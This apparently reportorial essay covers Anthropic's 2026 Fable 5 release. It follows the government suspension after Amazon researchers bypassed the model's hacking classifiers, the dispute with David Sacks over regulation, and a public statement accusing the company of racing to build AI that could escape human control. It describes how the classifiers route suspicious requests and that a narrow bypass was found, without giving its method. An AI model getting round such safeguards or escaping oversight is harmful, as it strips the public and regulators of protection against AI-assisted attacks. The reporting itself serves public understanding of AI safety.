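Critics such as Marcus and Thompson thought the June release undercut Anthropic's April warning. Their objection was that a model with these abilities should have been as dangerous to the public in June as in April, so either the release was unsafe or the warning was exaggerated.

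The reply is that the safeguards and the state of the world's software had both changed in the meantime. The release also followed the plan Anthropic had announced in April.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 differs mainly in its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for signs of hacking. When a classifier detects a suspicious request, it sends the request to an older, weaker model instead of Fable 5. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones were less likely to get through. The safeguards also covered sensitive questions about biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

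The argument based on repairs is much weaker. Glasswing's partners had fixed some of their own software, but by late May open-source maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The case for releasing Fable 5 in June therefore depended almost entirely on the classifiers, and someone bypassed them within days.

### The suspension

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

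The order followed a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner that invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026), a critical essay with a timeline drawn from press reports, Amazon's chief executive contacted the government on 11 June. Officials then pressed Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

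Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the order a misunderstanding. The company complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As far as it could tell, the bypass had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. Testers from the US government, AISI and private companies had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

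Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that required a transparent process and technical evidence.

According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, Amazon's report described a bypass that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China could gain access to the model. Alberto writes that Anthropic denied officials had ever mentioned China.

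Sacks gave his account on *All-In* on 19 June, two days after his long post about the fable. Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), a summary of the episode, reports that he denied politics was behind the order. He said Anthropic had already damaged officials' confidence by giving about 50 companies access to Mythos without consulting the White House. One was SK Telecom of South Korea, which officials suspected of having ties to China. By his account, Amodei played down the risk when Amazon reported the bypass. The Treasury secretary then called Amodei to ask for a temporary withdrawal, but he resisted until the formal letter came.

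Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

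### Who was right in June

On the technical question, Anthropic has the better published evidence. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, not the exploit code.

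Sacks's account is mainly about Anthropic's conduct, and the company's published statements contradict little of it. In both, the company judged the risk to be small and withdrew the models only under a legal order. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about whether that was reasonable. Officials who could not check the claim in an afternoon had a fair argument for pausing first and investigating afterwards, since a few days' lost sales would do far less harm than a serious attack. Sacks had made the same argument in April for taking Mythos seriously, and Anthropic had made a similar case for caution when it withheld the model.

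Anthropic's reassurance was also hard to believe for a reason that had nothing to do with wolves. A company with a new product on sale has a motive to call a fault minor whether or not it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would do so 95% of the time when the fault was minor and 70% of the time when it was serious. An official who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance of a minor fault at

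95 ÷ (95 + 70) ≈ 58%

That is slightly better than 50%, but not enough to settle a question of national security. Tests by someone outside Anthropic would have been much more useful.

The June episode was nearly the opposite of what happened to the boy in the fable. Officials took the danger of a reported bypass more seriously than Anthropic did and doubted the company's reassurances. If they had grown tired of false alarms, they would have dismissed the report. Their scrutiny was also not entirely limited to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

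Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad, which makes it harder to say how much of the distrust Mythos caused. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Alberto suspects that Anthropic made the quarrel worse on purpose. He argues that the company gained sympathy as an underdog, official confirmation that its models were dangerous, and some relief for its overloaded computers. The confirmation was useful to a company accused of inventing dangers. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the government's apparent ability to switch off its products was a risk to that plan. Withdrawing the model voluntarily would have made the company look responsible at less risk. A weakness in Alberto's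 theory is that he could have called that staged too.

The suspension also worried people abroad. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that, partly because of the June order, the British government started to assess what would happen if the country lost access to the leading American models. One concern was that British companies would be more exposed to AI-assisted attacks. That concern makes sense only for people who think the attacks are real and the models help defend against them.

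### From the "DMV for AI" to pacing the frontier

Sacks defended the June order, but he didn't want a permanent approval system. On the same episode, the *All-In* panel argued that alarming talk from companies such as Anthropic had led to regulatory capture by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could now act as gatekeepers. The panel preferred a coalition of developers that would set its own testing standards, as the video game industry does with its ratings.

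Anthropic's plan of 30 June was fairly similar. It proposed a voluntary industry standard and a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses by how much ability a technique unlocks, for how many kinds of attack, and how easy it is to find and use. But Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the panel had called gatekeepers, and it wanted the government to turn the eventual rules into law.

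The government had meanwhile acted much like a licensing office. When Fable 5 returned, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Sacks's defence of the order is awkward for his general position because an administration that can withdraw a model by letter, without published criteria, has more discretion than a regulator bound by statute.

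In July Sacks turned to open-weight models, saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He objected to calling Chinese models tainted by the theft of intellectual property, arguing that labelling them as stolen would deter American developers from using them. His examples in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* were two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

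The quarrel became more personal in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it, and again accused him of regulatory capture. He wrote that a new agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China pressed ahead.

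Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and spared smaller ones, by exempting companies with low revenue or covering only the most advanced models. He favoured leaving room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Kahn agreed with him on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less relevant to delay, Sacks's other worry, because restaurants do not have to submit each new dish for inspection.

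Sacks summed up the dispute by writing that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Neither position describes a false alarm, because both sides agreed that the technology was extremely powerful and disagreed about who should control it.

Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing AI development in early June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares. It suggested this might help society adapt, provided other developers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Marcus said the talk of a slowdown at both Anthropic and OpenAI looked like "pre-IPO marketing", an attempt to calm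 public anger before they sold shares. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argued in the same article that the companies were warning about the wrong things, because the real dangers of lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power were already here.

Amodei went further in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan to regulate the industry. Altman, who had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April, responded favourably, and so did Musk.

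Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so if they didn't want superintelligence they could "agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to two of the companies' requests. The first was for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel", as he put it. The second was for an approval process to replace ordinary product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He told CBS News that month, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

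Whether a company slows down is a better test of its sincerity than the crying-wolf charge, because it shows what the company does when caution is expensive. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) treated the failure to slow down as proof of a bluff. But a company can sincerely fear a race and still take part in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two developers values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 1 if it slows down alone. Each developer gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2, though a binding agreement to slow down would give them 3. One would expect companies in that position to ask for legal limits. One would also expect a cartel to ask for them, and Sacks was right that companies ahead of the field have the most to gain from freezing it.

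His alternative, product liability, is particularly weak against hacking because it relies on victims being able to trace the harm to a product. Victims of the autumn's attacks could seldom tell which model, if any, the attackers had used, so they would not have known whom to sue.

The communications scholar Dave Karpf thought Amodei was right about the danger of a commercial race. But he noted that Anthropic was winning it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) recommended taking Amodei's writing seriously enough "to stop entrusting him with so much power".

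### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's worst public embarrassment came from a group that included its natural allies. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also say the company uses safety branding to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

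More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Some have a stake in the matter, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Sacks is not among the roughly 90 people named on the site.

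The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the heads of groups that want to pause it. Marcus, who thought the Mythos announcement was overblown, signed, as did Nate Soares, who thinks Anthropic frightens people too little. They could agree that they did not trust the company, but not on whether it overstated or understated the dangers of AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they were united by alarm at a company that had persuaded itself that everyone would be better off if it dominated.

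Some of the centre's charges sound like Sacks's, but its evidence supports different complaints. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the centre accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, whereas Sacks had blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation. The phrase "self-serving regulation" could cover both complaints. The centre also objected that in February Anthropic had removed its unilateral commitments to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its written policy on safeguards. This complaint is about a broken promise, which can damage a company's reputation even if all its warnings are accurate.

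Anthropic's break with the safety movement also showed in criticism and protest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the "most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds better AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company in September. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the company's reply that it had set out to show that a developer could be both careful and commercially successful, and that it remained true to this vision.

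Anthropic's own staff seem to believe its warnings. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that his colleagues really think AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes the Pentagon as unpersuaded. However, the Pentagon's disbelief is about extinction rather than hacking, and the department was already in dispute with the company.

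### Customers, investors and the public

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to figures Kahn takes from Bloomberg. That 38% increase came over a period that included the suspension. However, sales are a poor measure of whether people believe a warning, because a programmer may pay for Claude because it writes good code and still think Anthropic's fears are nonsense.

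A few large customers were wary for a different reason. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen had restricted their use of Anthropic over fears about data, according to a headline The Information ran above Weinberg's *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. Nvidia was one of the first Glasswing partners, so it could take the hacking threat seriously and still hesitate to trust Anthropic with confidential data. Anthropic had acknowledged in June that its 30-day record-keeping for Fable 5 was a real drawback with customers.

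Anthropic's market value is a poor measure of its credibility, because investors care about future profits, and those who expect a catastrophe have little reason to discount one company's shares more than another's. The share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, although Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, but by 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

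The effect on the public is the hardest to judge. Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for turning Americans against AI. If he was right, people would have had to believe the warnings. Amodei blamed "a crisis of trust" that AI companies could end only by delivering the benefits they had promised, such as curing cancer. He called their failure to do so the most accurate criticism of his industry.

To test Sacks's prediction, pollsters would have to ask people, both before and after April, whether they believed Anthropic's warnings about hacking and, separately, whether they trusted the company. A general question about AI isn't enough, because someone terrified by Anthropic's warnings and someone who thinks they were all a sales pitch could both report an unfavourable view of AI.
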